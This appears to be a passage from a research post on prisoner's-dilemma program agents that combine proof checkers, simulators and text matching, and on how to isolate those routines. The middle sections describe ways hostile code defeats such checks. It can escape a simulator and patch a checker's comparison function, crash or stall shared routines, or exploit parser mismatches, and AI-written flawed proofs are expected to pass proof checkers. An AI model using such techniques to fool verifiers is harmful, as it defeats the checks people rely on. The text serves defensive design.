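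*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between its two authors. One expects that within a year a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The other hopes that fooling many different kernels at once will prove too hard, but relies more on examining a suspicious proof in other ways. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz file causes an error when it is written out as ordinary Lean source and run through the elaborator again.

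An agent could use this as a further check. It should share fewer weaknesses with a kernel than a second kernel would, because the elaborator does a different job. The drawback is that the agent would reject any honest proof that the conversion breaks.

### How one routine endangers another

The formulas also assume that the routines cannot affect each other. If they run inside one program, a hostile opponent can break this assumption without finding a proof that fools two checkers.

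Suppose an agent runs a simulator and a proof checker in the same Python process and requires both to accept. While the simulator runs the opponent's code, that code replaces the function the checker uses to compare statements, so that every comparison succeeds. The checker will then accept a valid proof of something trivial as a proof that the opponent cooperates. If the chance of such an escape is 1%, and each routine otherwise has an independent 1% chance of accepting the attacker, the agent cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.01%, instead of the 0.01% expected from two independent routines. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in a group of servers, where a single breach is enough if one compromised server can corrupt the others.

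A crash in one routine can also stop the others from working. If the proof parser crashes the whole agent before the text match runs, the agent gives no answer, even though the text match might have recognised the opponent. Under the 2013 tournament rules, it would then get 0 against a defector instead of 1.

One routine can stall the others because they share a time limit. An agent with a budget of 10 million steps might search for a proof first and simulate afterwards. If the search never ends for some honest opponent, it uses up the whole budget, even though the simulator would have recognised that opponent in 200,000 steps.

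When acceptance by any one routine is enough, the attacker can also choose which routine to fool. Multicore's entry in the 2020 contest fooled the group's text match, but a simulator would have run its real code. In an agent that stops at the first acceptance, the text match would have accepted the entry before the simulator started.

### Keeping the routines apart

The order of the routines is the easiest thing to change. Matching text and checking an exported proof do not require running the opponent's code, so the agent can do both and record the results before it simulates anything. If the opponent's code then escapes the simulation, it cannot change what the checker did, though it might still change the record.

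Running each routine in its own process also protects the record. Each process returns a single verdict, and the agent counts a crash as a rejection by that routine alone. A bug fixed in Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) is evidence for this design, because only hostile code in the same process as the kernel could exploit it.

Comparator nevertheless runs Lean's kernel inside its own process. According to Lean's documentation, this should be safe because the worst an exploit could do at that point is make the kernel accept a bad proof, and the same exploit should also work on a kernel in a separate process. This argument is reasonable for one kernel but weaker when two must agree, because a bug that corrupts memory, such as the overflowing reference counter of August 2026, might let a proof that exploits one kernel overwrite the other's result. Comparator avoids most of this risk by running nanoda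 as a separate program.

All the processes still share some parts, including the operating system and the hardware. In Comparator, the same tool also exports the proof for both kernels, so an error in it could cause both to give a wrong result, however different they are.

Separate budgets stop one routine from using up the steps the others need. If each routine gets 5 million steps, the simulator in the example above recognises its opponent however long the proof search runs. But the search can no longer use 7 million steps on an opponent that requires them. An agent can reduce this problem by alternating between the routines and, when one finishes early, giving its remaining steps to the others. If k routines take turns and one of them would recognise an opponent after n steps, the agent needs at most about kn steps to recognise it.

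A single shared parser prevents an opponent from presenting a different program to each routine. It also means that one parsing error misleads all of them. Which risk is greater depends on how the agent combines the verdicts:

| | Separate parsers | One shared parser |
|---|---|---|
| **All must accept** | the attacker may be able to give each routine its own forgery | one parsing error reaches every routine |
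| **Any may accept** | the attacker picks the worst parser | the attacker has only one parser to attack |

If acceptance by any one routine is enough, sharing a good parser is clearly better. If all the routines must accept, the agent can run two parsers and reject the opponent if their outputs differ. The attacker then needs an input that both parsers misparse in the same way, but the agent will also reject honest programs that use a feature the parsers handle differently. If the agent can get the referee's own parsed structure, that is better than either, because it is what the interpreter will run.

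### When another routine is worth carrying

Isolation reduces the danger that routines pose to each other but not the flaws that each one brings. Let x be the share of all opponents that a new routine newly recognises as partners and that would otherwise have defected in return. Let y be the share that are attackers whom only the new routine lets in. Each new partner raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2, and each new attacker lowers it from 1 to 0. The routine is therefore worth carrying if

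x(2 − 1) > y(1 − 0), or simply x > y.

If a simulator adds 8% of opponents as partners but also admits attackers that make up 3% of opponents, its net gain is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05 points per game.

For other payoffs, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Inspection also has a cost. If a share u of opponents reaches the new routine and each inspection costs c points, the condition becomes

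x(R − P) > y(P − S) + uc.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and no points deducted for inspection, this condition becomes 2x > y, so the agent gains if the new routine accepts fewer than two new attackers for each new partner. If 40% of opponents reach the simulator in the example, adding it raises the agent's average score as long as each inspection deducts less than 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125 points. Running the new routine last keeps u small, because the agent can skip it for opponents that an earlier routine has accepted.

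It is easy to overestimate x. Oesterheld showed that DupocBot, PrudentBot with a suitable θ and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with each other, so adding a simulator gives a proof-based agent no new partners among them. The gain has to come from programs about which the agent cannot find a proof, such as those that contain a large neural network. Adding a text match would not make CliqueBot cooperate, because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and an agent with an extra routine is not an exact copy.

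Adding a routine can even lose the agent existing partners, because it changes the agent's source code. Programs that recognised the old text, or whose authors supplied a proof about the old version, may now defect, so the agent's author should subtract them from x. Opponents that cooperate whatever the agent does need separate treatment, because recognising one lowers the agent's payoff from T = 3, for defecting against a cooperator, to R = 2, for mutual cooperation. If a share z of all opponents are newly accepted and cooperate unconditionally, the right-hand side grows by z(T − R).

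The share of admitted attackers, y, can rise suddenly. Suppose that 30% of opponents would attack if they could, and that with probability f they all have a working exploit for the new simulator. Then y averages 0.3f, and a simulator that adds 8% of opponents as partners breaks even when f is about 27%. Once someone publishes an exploit, f is 1 and the simulator loses 0.22 points per game. Honest authors then also have a reason to switch to attacking, since exploiting the agent earns 3 points and cooperating with it earns only 2. The agent's author therefore needs a way to remove a broken routine quickly.

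Requiring another checker to accept, in addition to the existing ones, is worthwhile if the points saved by stopping attackers exceed the points lost by rejecting partners. Suppose 90% of opponents send honest proofs and 10% are attackers. If lean4lean rejected honest proofs as often as it rejects the arena's valid ones (7 of 150), it would exclude 0.9 × 7/150 = 4.2% of all opponents. To make up for that, it would have to stop 42% of all attackers, not counting any that the existing checkers already stop. nanoda rejects two of the 150 valid proofs, so it would only have to stop 12%.
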